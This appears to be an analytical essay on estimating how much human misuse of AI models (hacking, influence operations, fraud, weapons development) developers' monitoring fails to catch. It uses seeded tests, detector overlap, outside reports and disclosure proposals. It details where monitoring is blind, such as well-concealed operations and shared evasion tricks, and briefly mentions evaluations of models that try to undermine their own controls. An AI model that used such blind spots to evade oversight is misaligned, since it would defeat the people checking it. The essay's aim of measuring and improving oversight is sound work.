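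Anthropic connects the same hotel attacks to GTG-20006, the Russian group that used Claude throughout its operations. Microsoft found a program that installed itself as "Cloud Sync Service", which matches "CloudSyncSvc" in Anthropic's list of the group's malware. An investigator could search a developer's logs for a name like that.

The security firm ReliaQuest published part of the story on 23 July 2026. Microsoft followed later that month, and Anthropic in September. These dates don't show who found the activity first. Microsoft says the hackers' AI-assisted operations began in February and that it has observed the Wi-Fi attacks since early May. Anthropic doesn't say when it first detected the activity.

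The discoveries may not have been independent either, since Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with its investigation. Anthropic may have caught the group by itself, or Microsoft may have led it to the accounts. Unless the companies disclose more, this case isn't evidence for or against Anthropic's monitoring.

### Criminal forums and other developers

Criminals trade AI tools and advice on underground forums. Dupont and colleagues collected conversations from these forums from January to July 2025 and found that criminals were debating which models to adopt and were generally sceptical that AI was useful for cyberattacks.

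This is some evidence that ordinary criminals were not yet relying heavily on AI in early 2025. We can infer little from it about late 2026, because models have improved so much since then. Skilled attackers also rarely discuss their work on forums, and some sellers exaggerate what their tools can do. Forum posts seldom describe a specific attack, so they are more useful to a developer for finding leads than for measuring a catch rate.

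Other AI developers can more easily provide specific cases. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its service, and Anthropic then found a Kenyan operator who used Claude to write political posts in batches of 50. The posts praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and were meant to look like the views of ordinary people. Anthropic found that the posts had reached no real audience, so victims or journalists would probably never have reported them.

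A tip from a competitor can reveal misuse that has no visible effect, but only if the actor uses both companies' models.

### What the public cases show about monitoring

For most of the cases with an outside element, nobody has published the fact that matters most for this check:

| Operation | Who found it first | Had the AI developer already caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda on Central African radio | All Eyes on Wagner | Apparently not |
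| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | OpenAI noticed related activity | Apparently not |
| PROMPTSPY | ESET | Google doesn't say |
| Break-ins at Mexican agencies | Gambit identified the AI use | Anthropic doesn't say, and OpenAI gives no date |
| Fake law firms | Not disclosed | OpenAI doesn't say |
| Hotel Wi-Fi espionage | Not disclosed | Anthropic doesn't say |

Both clear answers are misses, but a catch rate of zero out of two would be unfair to Anthropic. It mentions tips that led to new cases, but it has little reason to publish tips about operations it had already banned. If it had received tips about 20 operations and already knew about 18 of them, its catch rate for those 20 would be 90%.

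Of the nine influence operations Anthropic has publicly reported, it found two through tips, two through internal detections and five through internal or continuing investigations. It therefore found seven of the nine, or 78%, without crediting a tip. That figure can't serve as Anthropic's catch rate, because it covers only operations that Anthropic eventually caught and leaves out those that both Anthropic and outsiders missed.

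A developer could settle this by publishing three numbers each year: how many operations outsiders reported to it, how many of those it matched to its own logs, and how many it had already caught. These totals need not identify any customer or reveal how its detectors work. Because a developer benefits from saying it had already caught an operation, an outside auditor should check whether its case files predate the reports.

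### Why outsiders' cases are also a skewed sample

Even with full disclosure, the check measures the catch rate only for operations that outsiders can find. Outsiders are more likely to find actors who leave servers exposed, reuse recognizable code or attack many people at once. Developers probably catch these actors more often too.

If outsiders independently discovered 10% of the poorly concealed operations in the thousand-operation example and 1% of the well-concealed ones, they would find 90 of the first group and one of the second. The developer would already have caught 45 of these 91 on average, so the check would give a catch rate of about 49%, compared with a true overall rate of 45.5%.

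That error is small because 90% of the operations are poorly concealed. If the thousand were split equally between poorly concealed and well-concealed operations, outsiders would find 50 of the first kind and 5 of the second, and the developer would have caught about 25 of those 55. The check would give a catch rate of 46%, while the true rate would be 27.5%.

Put generally, the check estimates

sum of (N × o × c) / sum of (N × o)

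where N is the number of operations of each kind, o is the chance that outsiders find one and c is the developer's catch rate for that kind. The kinds that outsiders find most easily carry the most weight. Calculating a separate rate for each level of concealment would help, but in both examples outsiders find too few well-concealed operations to give a reliable rate for them.

The bias may be weaker for actors such as GTG-20006, who hide well from victims but not from the developer. An operation can also do the reverse, using the model little but attacking very publicly. If these patterns are common, operations that are easy for outsiders to find won't always be easy for developers to find.

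Early bans reduce the overlap between the developer's cases and those outsiders find, as they do in capture-recapture, and can make this check underestimate the catch rate. Suppose a developer catches 50 of 100 similar operations and stops most of those 50 before they do any damage. Outsiders later discover 5 of the 50 it caught and 20 of the 50 it missed. The developer caught only 5 of the 25 operations the outsiders found, so the check gives a catch rate of 20% when the true rate is 50%.

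Files from an attacker's server could reduce this problem if they mention earlier accounts that the developer banned, but most outside sources contain no such record. The check may therefore underestimate detection of poorly concealed operations that the developer stops early, and it will probably overestimate detection of careful ones. I would treat the result as a rough estimate for poorly concealed misuse and, at best, an optimistic one for the rest.

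### Would large-scale undetected misuse be visible?

One could argue that developers miss little misuse, because if thousands of undetected operations were running, their victims would be losing money and data, and the damage would show up in crime figures.

This argument can set a limit on the number of missed operations. Suppose each one causes h of extra recorded or unrecorded harm a year, and a share v of that harm reaches official records. If the records contain at most U of harm that other causes can't explain, the number of missed operations is at most

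U / (h × v)

For fraud, the limit can be useful. The operators of the Cambodian dating scam that OpenAI banned appeared, from their own messages, to be making thousands of dollars a day. At $5,500 a day, such a scam would take about $2 million a year. Suppose a country has $500 million in recorded fraud losses with no other known explanation. The US Department of Justice has found that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement, according to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* If 15% of the scam losses were recorded, up to about 1,700 undetected scams of this size could account for the $500 million.

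That would rule out tens of thousands of such scams, but there could still be a thousand. The limit also depends on an accurate estimate of h, which must exclude money that scammers would have taken without AI. OpenAI has found that criminals mostly add AI to work they already do. If AI increased each scam's takings by only $200,000 a year, the limit would rise to about 17,000 scams, so misuse could be very common even if fraud losses barely changed.

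Victims' complaints also show that a fraud happened, but not which model, if any, the fraudsters used. I think the visible-harm argument is fairly strong evidence against a huge amount of hidden, highly profitable AI fraud, but it is weak evidence against widespread use of AI to translate messages or write slightly better ones.

For influence operations, the argument depends on whether the operation attracts an audience. Google saw people use Gemini to prepare political material but did not find the resulting content in public. Most of the influence content Anthropic uncovered drew little or no response from real people. Thousands of similar failures could go unnoticed, with no effect on elections or even on online discussion.

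Spies try to keep v close to zero. GTG-20006 took over WhatsApp accounts and turned off read receipts so that the owners wouldn't notice it copying their messages. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. Outsiders discovered the group's hotel attacks, which affected networks in several countries, but they might never learn of a theft of one company's designs. A lack of visible damage is therefore very little evidence that espionage is rare.

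Preparation may cause no harm for years. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. In the past, governments, UN panels and other investigators uncovered such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. Someone who recovered parts of a later rocket might learn who had supplied them, but probably not that an AI model had helped to write the software.

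## Combining the measurements into one estimate

A developer that has planted test cases, compared two detectors and searched its logs for cases that outsiders found will have several estimates of what it missed. It's better to estimate each kind of operation separately, note which way each method is likely to err, and report a range than to average the estimates.

### Lining up the evidence

In the thousand-operation example, monitoring caught 450 of 900 poorly concealed operations and 5 of 100 well-concealed ones. The developer knows how many of each kind it caught, but not how many there were. Suppose it has also planted 100 seeds of each kind and run a second detector as good as the first, and that outsiders have reported 91 operations, only one of them well concealed. The ranges below are 95% intervals that account only for chance.

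| Evidence | Poorly concealed | Well concealed | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught cases | At least 450 | At least 5 | Far too low if read as totals |
| Seeded catch rate | 900 (750–1,130) | 100 (23–435) | Too low if seeds are easier to catch than real operations |
| Overlap of two detectors | 900 (840–960) | 35, with no shared cases | Too low if both detectors miss the same operations |
| Outside check | 900 (740–1,150) | No estimate | Too high if early bans keep caught operations from outsiders, too low if outsiders find the same conspicuous ones |

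Real results would never agree this closely. But for poorly concealed operations, even rough agreement would give the estimate some support, because the methods can fail for different reasons. The developer could report a range of 740 to 1,150. The overlap method's range is much narrower, but only because it uses hundreds of cases, and it doesn't account for differences in how easy the operations are to catch.

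The evidence on well-concealed operations is much thinner. An overlap of zero and a single outside case are both nearly useless. A review of 20,000 random accounts would find about two of the missed ones, which is consistent with a total anywhere from 17 to 366. The estimate therefore has to rely mainly on the seeds, which give a range of 23 to 435 and have a known direction of likely error.

The developer can at least set a firm minimum. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates harms from public records of AI incidents and excludes any estimate lower than the harm already recorded. Here, the two detectors and the outsiders have together found about 700 poorly concealed operations and 11 well-concealed ones. If investigators have confirmed them all, the true totals can't be lower.

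### If real actors hide twice as well as the testers

Seeds are probably easier to catch than the best-hidden real operations. Suppose the true catch rate for well-concealed operations is 2.5%, half the seeded rate. The five caught cases would then imply 200 such operations instead of 100. The next table shows how this changes five conclusions. It keeps the number of poorly concealed operations at 900 and uses the earlier invented harm figures of $10,000 per poorly concealed operation and $1 million per well-concealed one.

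| Conclusion | At 5% | At 2.5% | Catch rate at which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring misses most operations | 55% missed | 59% missed | 50% or more |
| Most harm comes from missed operations | 91% of harm | 95% of harm | 50% or more |
| Most operations are poorly concealed | 90% | 82% | Below about 0.6% |
| Most missed operations are poorly concealed | 83% | 70% | Below about 1.1% |
| One operation in ten is well concealed | 10% | 18% | Already wrong at 2.5% |

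The first four conclusions still hold, but the exact share of well-concealed operations changes, and the total harm rises from $109 million to $209 million.

The table's last column is the most useful because it doesn't require knowing the true catch rate. Someone who doubts that most operations are poorly concealed would have to argue that real actors are about nine times as hard to catch as the testers.

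Bad luck and unrealistic seeds can also occur together. Halving the catch rate doubles both ends of the seeded range, to 46 and 870. If there were 870 well-concealed operations, most of the missed operations would be well concealed, and the two kinds would be almost equally common overall. So the fourth conclusion is fairly safe if only one of these problems occurs, but not if both do.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to combine such uncertainties. They describe each estimate by a middle value and an *uncertainty factor* u, so that the 95% range runs from the middle value divided by u to the middle value times u. The seeded range of 23 to 435 has a middle value of 100 and a u of about 4.35. Suppose the developer thinks the true catch rate is probably half the seeded one, but that this guess could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way. If the two errors are independent, and each is symmetrical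 on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor comes from

ln u = √((ln 4.35)² + (ln 3)²)

This gives a u of about 6.3 and a range of roughly 32 to 1,250 operations around a middle value of 200. The factor of 3 is a judgement, and the developer should publish it so that others can substitute their own.

An estimate can be too vague to publish. When experts have to supply the range, Mengesha and colleagues decline to estimate if the range spans more than a factor of 100. The range above spans a factor of 39. If the guess about the seeds could be wrong by a factor of 10, the range would span a factor of more than 200, and the developer would do better to say that it doesn't know.

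In the example, the developer could therefore defend an estimate of 740 to 1,150 poorly concealed operations, of which monitoring caught 450. There were probably at least 20 well-concealed operations, and fewer than 900 if real actors are at most twice as hard to catch as the testers. The developer should add that it has no estimate for operations hidden in ways its testers didn't think of.

Changes over time can be easier to estimate than totals, because an error that stays the same from year to year cancels out. If the seeds are twice as easy to catch as real operations in both years, the ratio between the two years' estimates is still right. Random error doesn't cancel out this way. If each year's estimate has a random uncertainty of a factor of 4.35 in either direction, an apparent doubling of well-concealed operations is compatible with anything from a fall of three quarters to a 16-fold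 rise.

Which part of the range matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing how many investigators to hire might plan for the middle, while a developer deciding whether to release a model that could help with biological weapons should look at the pessimistic end. AISI suggests a way to make such decisions in its example of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The developer uses the results of attacks on its safeguards to model how much those safeguards discourage real misuse, then keeps measuring the risk after release and acts if it becomes unacceptable. Planting a few seeds regularly could supply part of that measurement.

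### Averaging doesn't remove a shared blind spot

Suppose there are 300 well-concealed operations, and 100 of them are hidden in a way that no classifier, tester, reviewer or outsider recognizes. Four methods each give an estimate of 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 60.

One method's 95% range might run from 82 to 318, which includes the true number. Averaging the four methods' estimates cuts the standard deviation in half, to 30, and narrows the range to between 141 and 259, which no longer includes the true number.

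In general, if m methods have independent random errors of standard deviation σ and a shared bias b, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²/m

Adding methods shrinks only the second term. In the example, b is 100, so even an estimate that combines a hundred methods would typically be off by about 100 operations.

Giving more weight to the most precise method can make the combined estimate worse. In the thousand-operation example, comparing the two detectors' full lists gives the narrowest range, so a standard weighted average would favour that method even though its range excludes the true total.

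Methods are more useful for checking each other than for producing more estimates that agree. A random sample can turn up kinds of misuse that testers should have included in their planted test cases, and an attacker's seized computer might reveal an operation that every internal method missed. That one case would help explain more about what those methods miss than a fifth estimate of 200.

### When monitoring catches nothing

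Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models. All the published hacking cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse case on Fable or Mythos was illicit distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train another model.

How much this silence shows depends on the catch rate. If each of k operations independently escapes with probability 1 − p, where p is the catch rate, the chance that monitoring catches none of them is

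(1 − p)^k

At a catch rate of 5%, ten operations would all go unnoticed 60% of the time. If no operations are caught, we can rule out a given number of them with 95% confidence only if the chance of missing that many is below 5%.

| Catch rate | Chance that ten operations all escape | Smallest number excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
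| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

So catching nothing can be good evidence that crude hackers were rare but poor evidence about careful ones. If 5% of careful operations get caught, someone who first thought zero and ten such operations were equally likely should, after catching none, raise their probability of zero from 50% to only about 63%.

Even the figure of 59 is valid only if the operations escape independently. If they all used the same trick, and the developer's monitoring had a 5% chance of recognizing it, there would be a 95% chance that all of them would escape, whether there were ten or a thousand.

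Anthropic's statement also could describe only the published hacking cases, since it appears in their introduction. Anthropic chose those cases for being notable and novel, so the statement would then provide little evidence about Fable and Mythos. It would be much more informative if it covered everything Anthropic found.

On the broader reading, chance alone probably wouldn't explain the absence of caught cases on Fable and Mythos. Suppose the two models carried 10% of Anthropic's traffic, and Anthropic caught 100 hacking operations on the models that carried the other 90%. If misuse and catch rates were the same on every model, Anthropic should have caught about 11 on Fable and Mythos, and the chance of catching none would be below one in 50,000. The models would have to differ in the amount of misuse, the catch rate or both.

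Anthropic points to safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful hacking tasks. This is plausible, and the Zhipu staff who gave up on Fable are an example. The safeguards could also affect how Anthropic records a case. Because Opus 4.8 takes over when Fable 5's classifiers detect hacking, an attack that began on Fable might count as an Opus case.

Restricted access would have a similar effect. If only approved customers could use a model, or if it was available for just part of the period, few attackers would have had the chance to misuse it. Others may not have wanted a more expensive model when a cheaper one did the job. And some may have used Fable or Mythos and hidden well. Different evidence would support each explanation:

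| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards stopped attackers | Many blocked hacking requests, after which the same actors gave up or moved to other models |
| Few attackers had access | Few accounts in total, and more attempts once access widened |
| Attackers didn't need these models | Few blocked requests despite open access, and cheaper models in files from attackers' servers |
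| Attackers hid better | A lower seeded catch rate than on Opus, or operations that later searches or outsiders found |

Seeded tests on Fable and Opus would be especially useful. If testers couldn't get useful hacking help from Fable at all, its safeguards would be a good explanation for the lack of caught cases there. If they could, and monitoring caught them less often than on Opus, that lack of cases would be worrying.

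The distillation case shows that Anthropic's monitoring could catch at least one kind of misuse on these models. But harvesting answers to train a model usually takes a great many requests, so it is probably much easier to notice than careful hacking.

### What a threat report would need to disclose

Readers could correct for much of the bias if developers published a few more facts with their cases.

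The most basic choice is what the developer counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public incident database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, because a few described whole groups of users. The count of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the count of harms rose at least 5,000-fold. A threat report that mixes counts of accounts, actors and operations could mislead readers just as badly.

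For each case, the developer should say how it found the operation, specifying at least whether it was through automated detection, its own investigation or an outside tip. It should also say when the operation began, when monitoring first flagged it and when the bans took effect. Readers could then separate the cases found by monitoring alone from those that required other help, and see whether long operations make up most of the list. The report should also say how many confirmed operations the developer left out.

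The period covered also has to be clear. Anthropic introduces its 2026 hacking cases as operations disrupted over six months, then dates them from December 2025 to August 2026. Depending on which period a reader uses, a monthly rate could be off by as much as 50%.

To estimate missed operations, readers would need the catch rate for each kind of actor, the number of seeds behind each rate, and a description of how testers prepared the seeds.

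To interpret a trend, readers would need to know how detection changed. If the count of well-concealed operations rose from 5 to 20 and the report listed 15 of the 20 as caught only by a new detector, readers would know that the old methods had again caught 5. They would also need figures for total use. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw counts mix up how readily people report incidents, how widely people use a system and how often it causes harm. If use of a model doubled, the number of caught cases might double too, even if the share of use that is misuse stayed the same.

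EU and California law don't fill this gap. As of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU required some AI companies to report serious incidents to authorities but didn't require anyone to combine the reports or share them publicly. California's rules covered only a few developers and the most serious events, and also didn't require publication.

Other industries measure how complete their records are. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Publishing a similar estimate for AI misuse would carry a risk that the wildlife figure doesn't, because people who misuse AI might change their behaviour in response.

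Some of these items are much more dangerous to disclose than others. Saying that an investigator found a case after three weeks reveals little, but naming the pattern that exposed the actor would help the next one avoid it. Total use and the number of unpublished cases are mostly commercial secrets. Publishing the dates of detector changes carries some risk, which a developer can reduce by naming only a broad category and waiting several months.

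Catch rates are the hardest figures to make a publication decision about. Publishing a rate of 2% for careful fraud could attract fraudsters who had assumed the risk was higher, or send them from a well-monitored service to a badly monitored one, though it wouldn't teach anyone how to hide. A high rate might deter people, but if developers published only their high rates, readers and criminals would soon infer that the missing ones were low. A reasonable compromise would be to publish broad bands, such as "below 10%", after a delay, and to let an independent assessor see the exact figures. The facts about individual cases are safe enough to publish that developers have little excuse for leaving them out.

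Penalties could make the figures unreliable. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems seldom combine learning from incidents with holding companies responsible, because fear of fines discourages honest reports. A developer that faced a fine for a low catch rate could plant seeds that are easier to catch, which is another reason to have someone else check the test.

### Whether outside assessors could check the figures

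Both Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors new access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors, so it shows evaluators more than it publishes and has them publish evidence and conclusions. This reasoning also fits catch rates well.

Anthropic's most extensive arrangement with an outside evaluator is with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly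 dispute.

That remit could include misuse monitoring. But Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the danger that a model itself pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Misuse by customers is a separate risk, and customer data is off limits.

The ban on customer data would prevent METR from reading a random sample of real accounts and probably from checking many case files. METR could still check seeded tests, because the planted accounts belong to testers. It could hold the list of planted accounts, compare it with Anthropic's dated records of what monitoring caught, and calculate the catch rates itself.

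Anthropic's other evaluators do work more closely related to misuse. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists tests of model safeguards as part of the consulting firm's work. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but Reuters reports that it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Neither job includes measuring how many operations monitoring misses, though Accenture's could grow to include it.

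OpenAI's first assessments are less relevant to misuse by customers, which happens after release. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying that the assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers the quality of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, and METR will look for bad behaviour by a model during one large training run.

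METR has also stress-tested one of OpenAI's monitors, and the two have provisionally agreed on a broader test. The skills used in this work would also apply to tests with seeded misuse, but the agreed work concerns misbehaving models. None of these assessments, as OpenAI has described them, would measure how many misuse operations OpenAI catches.

The terms of these assessments would also need to change. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that no assessor can see the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says no standards exist yet for such assessments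 and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. For a check of catch rates, it is essential that the assessor, not the company, choose the seeds and the case files to examine.

Even with access, assessors may have too much material to review themselves. When two METR employees and another researcher investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, they had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Assessors who used agents to look for missed misuse would first need to measure the agents' catch rate.

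A seeded test spread over several months would also be hard to fit into OpenAI's pilots, since Apollo's lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks.
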